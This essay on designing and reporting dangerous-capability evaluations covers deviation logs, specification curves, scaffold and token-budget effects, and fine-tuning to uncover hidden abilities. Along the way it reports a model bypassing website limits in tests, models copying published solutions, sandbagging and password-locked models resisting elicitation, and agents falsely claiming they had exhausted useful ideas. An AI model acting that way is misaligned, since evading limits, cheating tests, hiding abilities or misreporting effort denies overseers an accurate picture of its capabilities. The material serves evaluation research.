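In October 2026, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after its model Claude submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. If an Anthropic team had registered a hacking test with web access and then lost that access after the development work, it could not have run the test as registered.

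In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards off. But a setup error had given the models more initial access than AISI intended, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes as a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

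A deviation log might record the two changes as follows. The timing in the first column and the follow-up work in both are illustrative.

| Field | Anthropic's web access | AISI's starting access |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Tools | Test environment |
| Original plan | The agent can use the live web | The agent starts with a set level of access to the network |
| What happened | The agent had no live web access | The agent started with more access than planned |
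| Reason | The company withdrew access after unintended actions on real websites | Setup error |
| Timing | After development and before the test runs | In place when the runs began; the log should add when the team noticed and which results it had seen |
| Direction | Harder for the model | Easier for the model |
| Reader impact | A failure may reflect the missing tool | A success may depend on the extra access |
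| Follow-up | Install common software and save copies of manuals, then repeat some development tasks | Repeat some runs with the intended access |

If each log said only "network access differed from the plan", a reader could easily draw the wrong conclusion. If Anthropic's hypothetical team reported that its model failed, the missing web access would be a reason to doubt that the model was harmless. AISI's models succeeded with extra access, so they might not have done as well from the intended starting point.

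The size of that doubt depends on what the models did with the extra access. The error would hardly matter if the transcripts showed that they never used it. But if every successful attack began with it, AISI would have shown that the models can take over a hardened network from a privileged position, which is still alarming but a narrower claim.

An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved Zero Energy. If it had the same head start, the error that weakens the evidence about the newer models makes this model's failures more convincing, because it failed even with the extra help.

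A log should also include interrupted runs, which AISI's phrase "every completed run" leaves out. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that an unrelated infrastructure problem had stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run after the model had completed the other 11. Its success rate is 100% of completed runs or 92% of attempts. The difference is unimportant here, but if testers could omit interrupted runs without saying so, they could also hide results they didn't like.

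Removing web access is hard to classify because it blocks both legitimate uses and cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that models mostly used the internet to install software. In hacking tests, they also read manuals and consulted FactorDB, a database of large numbers and their factors, which can help with some encryption puzzles. CAISI considered all of these uses legitimate, but models could also look up published solutions, which is cheating.

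Suppose a model with web access solves 24 of 40 tasks. The transcripts show that it copied a published answer in six of them, needed software or a manual from the web in five, and solved the other 13 without help. If the team cuts off the web and changes nothing else, the score might fall to 13. But a real attacker would have the software and manuals and usually no published answer, so the most realistic score is 18. Cutting off the web could therefore replace an overestimate of six tasks with an underestimate of five.

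A log entry with only "score likely to fall" would be correct but not very useful. The log should list the drop from stopping cheating separately from the drop from losing a legitimate tool. CAISI's solution for hacking tests is to allow software installation and access to approved websites, but it runs coding tests entirely offline.

CAISI also found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, with internet access while other testers ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify which setting to use, and CAISI discovered the difference by reading the other testers' transcripts. Testers can't log a departure from a condition nobody wrote down, so even an open-ended plan should list the tools and access the model will have at the start.

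The people who record which way a change affected the results may have a stake in what they write. A developer whose model had just failed could write that the loss of web access "probably made little difference." The team can check by running some development tasks with and without web access, but it needs enough runs to distinguish the effect from chance. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times and found that the same agent often gets different results on the same task under identical conditions. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 20 tasks, two single passes under identical conditions will differ by three or more tasks about 43% of the time. With five passes under each condition, the averages will differ by that much about 4% of the time.

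## The case for reporting results across many test setups

A deviation log shows readers how a team chose among the possible setups. Some researchers would rather the team ran many setups and published every result, so that readers don't have to trust its choice of a single setup. Psychologists developed this idea for analysing data they had already collected. Capability testers have to adapt it because every new setup needs new runs and because they care more about the best result than the typical one.

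### Multiverses and specification curves

Before researchers can analyse data, they have to make choices such as whom to exclude and how to group people. In *Increasing Transparency*, Steegen and colleagues (2016) proposed a "multiverse analysis", in which researchers list every reasonable option for each choice, combine the options in every way that makes sense, and run the analysis on all the resulting data sets.

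Steegen and colleagues reanalyzed a published claim that fertility affects how religious women are, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original researchers had reported a p-value of 1.2% in their first study. Steegen and colleagues found four choices in that study with more than one reasonable option, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, and a fifth that also affected how the researchers calculated those days. Together these choices produced 120 data sets, of which only seven gave a significant result. Preregistration would not have exposed how much the result depended on these choices, because the researchers could have registered one of those seven analyses in good faith and readers would not have known about the other 113.

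A specification curve plots the results in order of size and marks the choices behind each one. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson introduced the method in *Specification Curve* (working paper 2015, journal version 2020). They applied it to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They ran 1,728 reasonable analyses, whose estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and 37 were statistically significant. To see how many would be significant by chance, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and repeated all the analyses each time. At least 37 analyses were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffles, so the original result looked like chance.

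The same approach works for a capability test. Suppose a team gives a model 40 hacking tasks, using three prompts, two scaffolds and two token budgets, one ten times the other. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 setups. The table shows invented counts of tasks solved.

| Prompt | Simple scaffold, small budget | Simple scaffold, large budget | Planning scaffold, small budget | Planning scaffold, large budget |
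|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Worked examples | 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |

On a specification curve, these results would run from 1 to 12, and the marks would show that the top three all combined the planning scaffold with the large budget. With plain instructions, either change alone adds one task, and both together add five. A team that tried one change at a time might have dropped both changes. With more than two token budgets, the team could also plot the score at each level of computation, which is the capability curve that *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends.

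Vaccaro's anchoring experiment used a much larger grid of 2,430 setups, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor (an irrelevant number) and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. A score of zero on the anchoring index means the anchor had no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1.

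Some of that spread is unrelated to arbitrary choices, because models, like people, may differ in how easily an anchor sways them. For a test of one model, the useful figure is how much results vary when the model stays the same.

### How far the setup moves a score

Changing the scaffold often moves a model's score by 15 points or more. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses the public leaderboard for SWE-bench, a set of programming problems. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved from 168 to 317 of the 500 problems. These entries were not a controlled experiment, so other differences between the submissions may explain part of the gap.

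Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a controlled and preregistered comparison. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant, which may require searching the web, reading files and working through several steps. Five models each used three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
- A scaffold in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out.
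- A scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold. This 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct also had different tools from the other two setups, contrary to the registered plan, so the tools may explain some of the gap.

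Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. But on the harder questions, with the faulty runs excluded, Opus had the largest gap of the three Claude models even though it was the strongest. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points. A tester therefore can't assume that a scaffold that made little difference to one model will make little difference to another.

Prompt wording also affects scores. In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tried 61 types of prompt on ten models that work with images, most of them now old, and found that small changes could shift accuracy by up to 15%.

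The setup can change which model looks strongest. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely rankings of the same models agree across different scaffolds, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where they carry out tasks on websites. Both estimates are uncertain, but their uncertainty ranges do not overlap.

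In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered a specification curve for AI tests, although the benchmarks measured traits such as bias and flattery instead of dangerous capabilities. The curve mostly varied the analysis, such as by leaving out a benchmark or changing how unreadable answers were counted. A scaffold that split questions into parts lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average, and the effect was significant in all 18 of the main analyses. Results were much less stable for a scaffold that used a second agent as a critic. The headline estimate was a drop of 0.8 points in measured safety, but 74.2% of the 384 exploratory analyses found a significant improvement.

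Gringras registered a curve of about 1,000 to 2,000 analyses, later reduced it, and disclosed the change in a deviation log. Without the registered number, readers could not have known that the curve was smaller than planned.

### Why a danger test looks at the maximum

Social scientists usually want to know whether an effect holds across most reasonable analyses, so they look at the middle of the curve. Simonsohn and colleagues use the median effect as one of three summary figures. Steegen and colleagues suggest averaging the p-values, and say the average represents a registered study with randomly chosen options.

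Attackers try different setups and keep the one that works. In the twelve-setup example, the median is 3.5 tasks out of 40, or about 9%, well below the sample cyber plan's threshold of eight tasks. The best setup, which combines the planning scaffold, the worked examples and the large budget, solves 12, or 30%. A developer who went by the median would treat the model as under the threshold, even though anyone with that setup could exceed it.

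Averages can also hide large effects that cancel out. Splitting questions into parts raised the average score on Gringras's flattery benchmark by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Testers still have to say whether the maximum they report is for the best single setup or for all setups combined. The best single setup solves 12 tasks, but the others may solve some that it misses, so all twelve setups together might solve 15. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* reports that scaffolds can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. An attacker who can retry would switch scaffolds after a failure, so the combined figure may be more realistic. But it also includes twelve times as many attempts, which may explain part of the gain. A team could check this by giving the best setup the same number of attempts and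 comparing the results.

The rest of the curve is worth publishing too. If ten of the twelve setups crossed the threshold, a careless beginner would probably find one that worked. If only one did, an attacker would need more skill or luck. In either case, the median isn't a good basis for deciding whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

### Padding the grid, or leaving things out

A developer could easily lower the median by adding poor setups. For example, it could add a tiny third token budget to the twelve-setup grid. If the model solved 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 tasks in the six new setups, the median would fall from 3.5 to 2.5, although the model had not changed. The grid would also look more thorough, with 18 setups instead of 12.

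*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) describes the same danger in psychology, where it usually arises by accident. Five choices with two options each produce 32 analyses. If one option is clearly better each time, only one of those analyses, or 3%, uses the better option every time. With three options per choice, the figure is 0.4%. The median result then mostly reflects analyses that include at least one clearly worse option.

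Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend asking, for each choice, whether there is good reason to think the options are equivalent. Two wordings of the same instruction probably are, so a capability tester could include both. Withholding a tool the model plainly needs makes the test worse, so a team should include that setup only to learn how much the tool matters. Asking for step-by-step reasoning is an uncertain case, because it helps on some benchmarks and hurts on others. They advise treating a multiverse of uncertain choices as exploratory.

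The maximum score is unaffected by poor setups but can fall if good ones are left out. If the team in the example had tested only the simple scaffold, its best result would have been four tasks. A team can leave out good setups without meaning to hide a capability. Starace turned off the models' reasoning modes, contrary to the plan, because pilot runs had shown unpredictable costs. The comparison between scaffolds stayed fair, but the best scores may be well below what the models could have achieved with reasoning on. A dangerous capability test that did the same could miss a capability in every setup.

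### Why the best score is too high

The highest of many scores is partly luck, as with the best arm of a drug trial. If all twelve setups had a true success rate of 15%, each would solve six of the 40 tasks on average, below the threshold of eight. But the best of the twelve would average 9.9, and there is a 97% chance that at least one would reach the threshold. With 100 such setups, the best would average 12.2. Two developers who ran different numbers of setups therefore can't fairly compare their highest scores.

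These figures assume that the tasks are equally hard and that the results are independent. The bias would be smaller if the model nearly always solved the easy tasks and nearly always failed the hard ones, because its scores would vary less by chance.

Scores can vary a lot between test setups, and even between runs of the same setup. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on 15 simulated customer-service tasks and found that changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to four tasks. When it repeated one setup unchanged, the score went from 11 to 13. The SWE-bench leaderboard had five cases in which the same model and scaffold appeared more than once. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged*, the scores in these cases differed by a median of 27 problems out of 500, and in one case by 116.

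In the example with equal setups, the winner's score would fall back to about six on unused tasks. Repeat runs also help. If the team ran every setup five times and averaged the scores, the best of the twelve would average about 7.7 instead of 9.9. But repeats can't correct for a setup that happens to suit those 40 tasks, so the team would still need new tasks.

Fresh tasks eventually run out. Vaccaro mentions work by Dwork and colleagues (2015) on a reusable holdout, which lets researchers check many ideas against the same hidden data. A program holds the data and compares them with the researchers' own development results:

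1. If the two results are close, the program returns only the development result.
2. If they differ by more than a set margin, it returns the hidden result with some random noise, and uses up part of a fixed allowance.
3. It also adds noise to the margin, so that researchers can't work out exactly where it lies.

If a setup solved 45% of the development tasks and 44% of the hidden ones, the program would probably return 45%. If it solved only 30% of the hidden tasks, the program might return 31%. The researchers would then know they had tuned too closely to the development tasks, but they would learn too little about the hidden ones to tune to those as well.

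An outside body such as AISI could run a program like this, but the method suits data sets with thousands of items and would work poorly with 40 tasks. At a true success rate of 15%, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of almost six points, so the margin would have to be very wide. The method also relies on cheap checks of the hidden data, but a capability tester has to run the agent on every hidden task. At the sample plan's cap of $1,600 per attempt, a single check with one attempt at each of 40 tasks would cost up to $64,000. For most dangerous capability tests, one final run on fresh tasks is probably better value.

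### What a grid costs

Reanalysing old data costs almost nothing, so Simonsohn and colleagues could repeat 1,728 analyses on 500 shuffled data sets. Running a model again costs more, but testing many setups can still be affordable when the tasks are short. Starace completed 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs. Based on logged token counts, each correct answer cost between $0.14 and $1.20, depending on the model, scaffold and difficulty, so the whole comparison cost less than $7,100, excluding debugging.

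Better elicitation did not always cost more. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the plan-then-execute scaffold had both the highest accuracy (86%) and the lowest cost per correct answer ($0.23). A team that had picked a poor scaffold could have spent more money and still measured lower accuracy.

A hacking test is far more expensive. Under the sample cyber plan, five attempts at each of 40 tasks cost up to $320,000 for one setup. If the twelve-setup grid used a small budget of $160 per attempt and a large one of $1,600, the full grid would cost up to about $2.1 million. The sample plan allows at most $800,000 of computation for a guided search and the final test together.

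The number of setups in a grid also multiplies with every new choice. Turtayev and colleagues made roughly six changes to their agent on InterCode-CTF, and testing every combination would have taken 64 setups. Reading the logs after each version let them test far fewer and find changes, such as installing the RSA tool, that they might never have included in a grid.

A grid has an advantage over a guided search when two changes work only together, as the planning scaffold and large budget do in the example. It also keeps the team from stopping at a convenient score. Starace did not run a guided search alongside the grid, so the study can't show which method would have found more capability for the same money.

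When a specification curve is too large to run in full, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend running a random sample of it. A random sample estimates the median well but the maximum poorly. If only one of 64 setups succeeds, a random sample of 16 will miss it 75% of the time. When a danger test has too many combinations to run, testers would do better to spend their money following up the most promising ones.

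### Registering the grid and the rule

A team can commit to a range of test setups in advance and still search for better ways to elicit the capability. Under Vaccaro's option of registering such a range, the rule for combining the results could be a specification curve, a pooled estimate or a worst-case summary (for a dangerous capability, the highest score).

The sample cyber plan could include the twelve-setup grid as follows:

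| Stage | Illustrative commitment |
|---|---|
| Choosing the grid | The team registers the 12 setups and explains why an attacker might use each one. An outside reviewer may replace up to 3 of them. |
| First runs | Every setup gets 1 attempt at the same 10 development tasks, at a cost of up to $105,600. |
| Guided search | The team improves the most promising setups with the remaining $182,400 of search money, enough for 5 passes through all 20 development tasks. |
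| Choosing the winner | The 3 best setups from the grid or the search each get 2 new attempts at all 20 development tasks. |
| Final score | The winner gets 5 attempts at each of the 40 unused test tasks. |
| Decision | If it solves 8 or more tasks, the developer treats the model as over the threshold. |
| Report | The team publishes the results of all 12 original setups and every setup from the search. |

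The reviewer's replacements make it harder for a developer to register twelve weak setups, and the guided search can find improvements that neither the team nor the reviewer thought of at the start.

The rule needs more detail than "report the maximum". It should specify how many attempts each setup gets, whether to combine tasks solved by different setups, and how to handle broken runs. In Starace's comparison, changing only how broken runs were handled moved Opus's gap from 28 points to 14.

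The team could run the developer's next model on the same twelve setups to compare it with the current one. They could also add the best setup from the previous search as a thirteenth and report its result separately.

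## Does spending more effort reveal more capability?

A plan that fixes the amount of effort needs a unit to measure it in. The sample cyber plan uses staff hours, dollars of computation and fine-tuning runs, and many testers also set a token budget. A commitment in any of these units reassures readers only if more effort tends to uncover more of what the model can do. If every model stopped improving at one million tokens, a promise to use 50 million would raise the cost of the test without uncovering anything more.

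### Tokens in hacking tests

The best evidence that more effort reveals more capability comes from tests with larger token budgets. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published results from private hacking tasks with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The larger budgets helped both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

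Individual long runs were cheap. AISI's averaged about $10, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's averaged from under $1 on the easier tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

A run of 50 million tokens can cost so little partly because most of the tokens are repeats. An agent rereads its history at every turn, so an agent with 100,000 tokens of history uses ten million tokens over its next 100 turns, nearly all of them text it has already read. AI companies usually charge much less for text that a model has just processed. A plan should therefore state whether its token budget counts everything the model reads or only what is new. The same budget can also look very different in dollars and in tokens. At AISI's highest cost, the sample plan's cap of $1,600 per attempt would buy more than 1.3 billion tokens.

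AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. For example, it suggests a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 percentage points. Going from 50 million to 60 million tokens would then add only about 1.4 points, and gaining another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt, 25 times as many. At the same price per token, a $60 run would then cost $1,500.

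Other hacking tests also show large gains from bigger token budgets. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tests models on multi-step attacks against two simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, when Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task that the model could solve half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

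### Beyond hacking

AISI's March results came only from hacking tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen and colleagues at AISI, June 2026) covered other subjects as well. Its main experiment tested six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold. Each model attempted every task ten times. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

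A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but a second model ended the run if three answers in a row meant the same thing. When the history grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. The table shows how much the average score rose from the budget testers usually allow to the largest budget in the experiment.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
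|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

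The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The team also used earlier data from two hacking tests. On a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

The gains in programming were small partly because the usual token budgets are already large. A later post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The two results are consistent because most of the improvement came before the usual limit. Reporting that more tokens made little difference is therefore uninformative unless the tester also gives the starting budget.

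McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if its recent growth is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. If y(B) is the score at the largest budget, B, the growth rate is

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Suppose a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 60.2% at 10 million. Its score is growing by about 0.7 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, so the curve counts as flat. If the second score were 61%, the rate would be about 3.3 points, and the curve would count as still rising.

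On HealthBench, every model's score stopped rising within the usual 16,000 tokens. The models had no tools and little to check their answers against. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can test its own work, such as by running code or trying an attack. If so, a large token budget makes a negative result much more convincing in a hacking test than in a written test of biological knowledge, where the same money might be better spent on expert prompting or fine-tuning. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that the scaffold or the AI grader may also explain why the HealthBench scores stopped rising.

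Feedback made a large difference on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly added 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it was not. Someone attacking a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, so a hacking test that withholds this information may understate the risk. Feedback can take longer in biology, where someone following a model's advice on growing a virus may not know for weeks whether it worked.

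Some evidence suggests that spending more tokens always stops improving performance eventually. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined. This fits AISI's results if newer models level off later, as most of them did on FrontierMath. Performance can level off because a model has reached the limit of its ability or because it has little of the test left to complete. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving, apparently because it had reached its limit. The much stronger Claude Mythos Preview stopped improving when it had completed most of the steps.

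### One long run or several short ones

A team can spend the same tokens on a single long attempt or on several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% |
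| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

For this comparison, an answer on HealthBench passed if it scored above a set level. Performance stayed flat as runs got longer, but splitting the tokens across ten short runs raised the share of passes by 28 points. Part of that gain depends on a grader picking the best of the ten answers, which a novice asking about medicine or biology might not be able to do. Newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

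Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, studied problems on which an agent can keep improving its answer, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems and compared their progress with the simplest alternative, starting from scratch each time and keeping the best result.

The gain from starting again follows a simple rule. Suppose one person makes n independent attempts and another makes m. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it belongs to the first person is n/(n + m). On the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings, this is a lead of

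400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Ten times as many attempts therefore give a lead of 400 points, or a 91% chance of having the better result.

At first, some agents improved faster than this because they could build on their earlier work. Later they improved more slowly, and by the largest budgets all four were gaining less from continuing than they would have from starting fresh. Splitting the budget into a few sessions worked best. On a puzzle about packing shapes, with 100 million tokens in total for each approach, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short sessions by 355. At those margins, three sessions would produce the better answer about 82% of the time against one long session and 89% of the time against ten short ones.

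A plan that sets a token budget should also state how the team will divide it and what the agent will know about it. In a note on measures of ability, METR (2026) points out that someone who expects to work for a week will plan differently from someone who expects to work for a day. It recommends telling agents their budget, although the size of the effect is unclear. If testers draw a capability curve by taking the 10-million-token score from partway through a 50-million-token run, that score may be lower than the score of an agent that had planned for 10 million.

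### Why AISI still uses a small budget

The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI calculates an 80% time horizon, the length of hacking task that a model should solve four times out of five. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimates that increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises this horizon from roughly 2 to 14 hours for the leading models. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

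The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. AISI had earlier said the longest task in the set was 12 hours long, so it probably had to extrapolate, and only six of the tasks took eight hours or more.

Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI examined 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. It found that the fewest tokens any agent had needed to complete a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, although individual tasks varied a lot. A single token cap for every task therefore cuts off the longest ones first. The Last Ones, for example, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

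Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why token costs may rise. A model may be doing a larger task, or it may be using more tokens on a task of the same size. Suppose a model fails an eight-hour task at 2.5 million tokens and succeeds at 20 million. If it needed most of those tokens to work through the steps once, the first cap was too small for the task. If it succeeded only on its eighth attempt from scratch, the extra tokens gave it more attempts. METR's rule of setting the budget at twice the cost of human labour helps with caps that are too small, because it gives longer tasks more tokens.

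AISI still caps one series of tests at 2.5 million tokens, which keeps scores comparable over time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the leading models would solve so many tasks without the cap that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

AISI says that its cap of 2.5 million tokens understates what models can do, but a developer might still register the same cap for a safety test and cite AISI as a precedent. The cap suits AISI's series because it keeps scores down, which a safety test should never do. A developer could use the small budget to follow the trend and a much larger one to decide on safeguards. METR's note on measures of ability suggests that a single score is enough only if scores level off at a fairly low budget. AISI is also trying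 to define "minimum informative budgets", which would help testers judge when a budget is large enough.

### Spending the same amount better

A token budget does not specify how well the team uses the tokens. In June 2026, researchers tested this by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to work out a hidden judge's taste in poems. Claude wrote instructions for a smaller model, which composed the poems. Claude then sent the poems to the judge in batches and received scores. The budget was the number of poems the judge would score.

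The researchers tried changes that weren't specific to poetry. They told the agent that high scores were possible and advised it to keep looking for different kinds of ideas. They also changed the scaffold so that a fresh agent took over with a summary and all the files whenever the agent submitted its work. Together these changes roughly doubled the final score at every budget. With GPT-5.5 and a budget of 1,000 poems, adding only the sentence saying that high scores were possible raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412.

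Telling a model that it can succeed takes almost no effort, so a capability tester should probably try it. In a capture-the-flag test the claim is also true, since the designers know that the flag is there. An attacker facing a real network would not know whether there was a way in, but could still tell the model that there was.

Agents with the same budget of poems used different numbers of tokens. With a budget of 10,000 poems, agents with the improved prompt used about 1.3 times as many tokens as those without it. With a budget of 1,000, two methods of frequently clearing the agent's history raised token use to about 2.4 times as much. Per token, these agents improved at about the same rate as agents with only the improved prompt, but they kept going for longer. A plan that fixed the number of tokens would therefore have shown a smaller advantage.

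As the budget grew, agents left more of it unused, so the researchers tried to make them use it. In one version, they told the agent it would get its final evaluation only after using 95% of the budget. It began sending very large batches of poems from instructions it had already tested, which used up the budget but taught it little. In another version, the software responded to every submission by telling the agent to work harder. In 13 of 15 such runs, the agent replied that it had run out of useful ideas or had found the best solution, although these runs had on average more than half their budget left. Agents that handed over to a fresh copy scored higher with the same budget, so improvement was still possible.

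This was one team's experiment on an unusual task, and the size of the gains may not carry over to hacking or biology. But it shows that a team can meet a minimum level of spending without learning anything. A tired human team could do the same by spending its last $50,000 on repeats of an agent it already knew would fail. To prevent this, the plan could count toward the minimum only runs that test a new change or settle a stated question, and require a reviewer to check the log.

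The choice of scaffold also limits what extra effort can reveal. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds on 300 programming problems, all using GPT-4o, by then an old model. Only 52 problems were solvable with every scaffold. With the best scaffold, GPT-4o missed 37 problems that it solved with at least one of the others. With each of the other four, it missed between 65 and 82 such problems. A team that put all its effort into one of these scaffolds could have mistaken many of those misses for limits of the model.

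### How much fine-tuning is enough

The sample cyber plan allows up to three fine-tuning runs. A run is an odd unit of effort, because a run on 20 carelessly written examples counts the same as a run on 2,000 excellent ones. To find out which elicitation methods work, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. They make these by training a capable model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password.

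*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a harder version of the password-locked model, called the circuit-broken model. Researchers train a password-locked model so that both its answers and its internal workings differ when the password is missing. They expect this to make the hidden ability harder to recover.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compares several ways of recovering the hidden abilities:

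| Method | What the tester does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Changes the text the model receives | Recovered the ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but not that of the circuit-broken model on a code-writing task |
| Steering | Alters the model's internal activity while it runs | Failed on the multiple-choice questions, and on the code-writing task with the circuit-broken model |
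| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further | The only method that recovered the circuit-broken model's ability to write code |

Combining methods also seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning whenever testers can do it. The code-writing result shows why a plan should distinguish between kinds of effort. A team could spend 400 hours on prompts like these, report its effort honestly and still miss an ability that fine-tuning would have revealed. A plan that requires some fine-tuning therefore supports a negative result better than one that only permits it.

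Training a model to reveal a capability can take little data. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to unlock a password-locked model, even if they covered only a narrow part of the hidden ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers, often worked without demonstrations but was less reliable. Wei and colleagues also used a small training set, 33 successful runs on InterCode-CTF, although their model had not been trained to hide its abilities.

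The quality of the demonstrations may therefore matter more than their number, and quality is hard to quantify. A computer can confirm that a hacking demonstration works, but a biology demonstration may need an expert to write it and a laboratory to check it. A useful plan would give the number of training runs and demonstrations, where the demonstrations came from and how the team will verify them.

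Unlocking a password-locked model is only weak evidence that testers could recover every kind of hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that such models may be easier to unlock than ones that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed with specially trained models in *Exploration Hacking* that a model may also resist training meant to draw out its abilities.

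### What an hour of testing buys

Staff hours are the hardest unit to interpret. The experiments above varied tokens, prompts, scaffolds and training, but did not measure how much an extra hour of a tester's work added. They therefore cannot show whether the sample plan's 400 hours is high or low, or how much 400 hours of work by experts differs from the same amount by beginners.

Two results offer indirect clues. On AISI's simulated networks, using more tokens brought gains without requiring much skill from the person running the model. In Hong and colleagues' trial of laboratory novices, the heaviest users of the models were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Neither result covers scaffold building, which takes skill and gave Turtayev and colleagues most of their gains.

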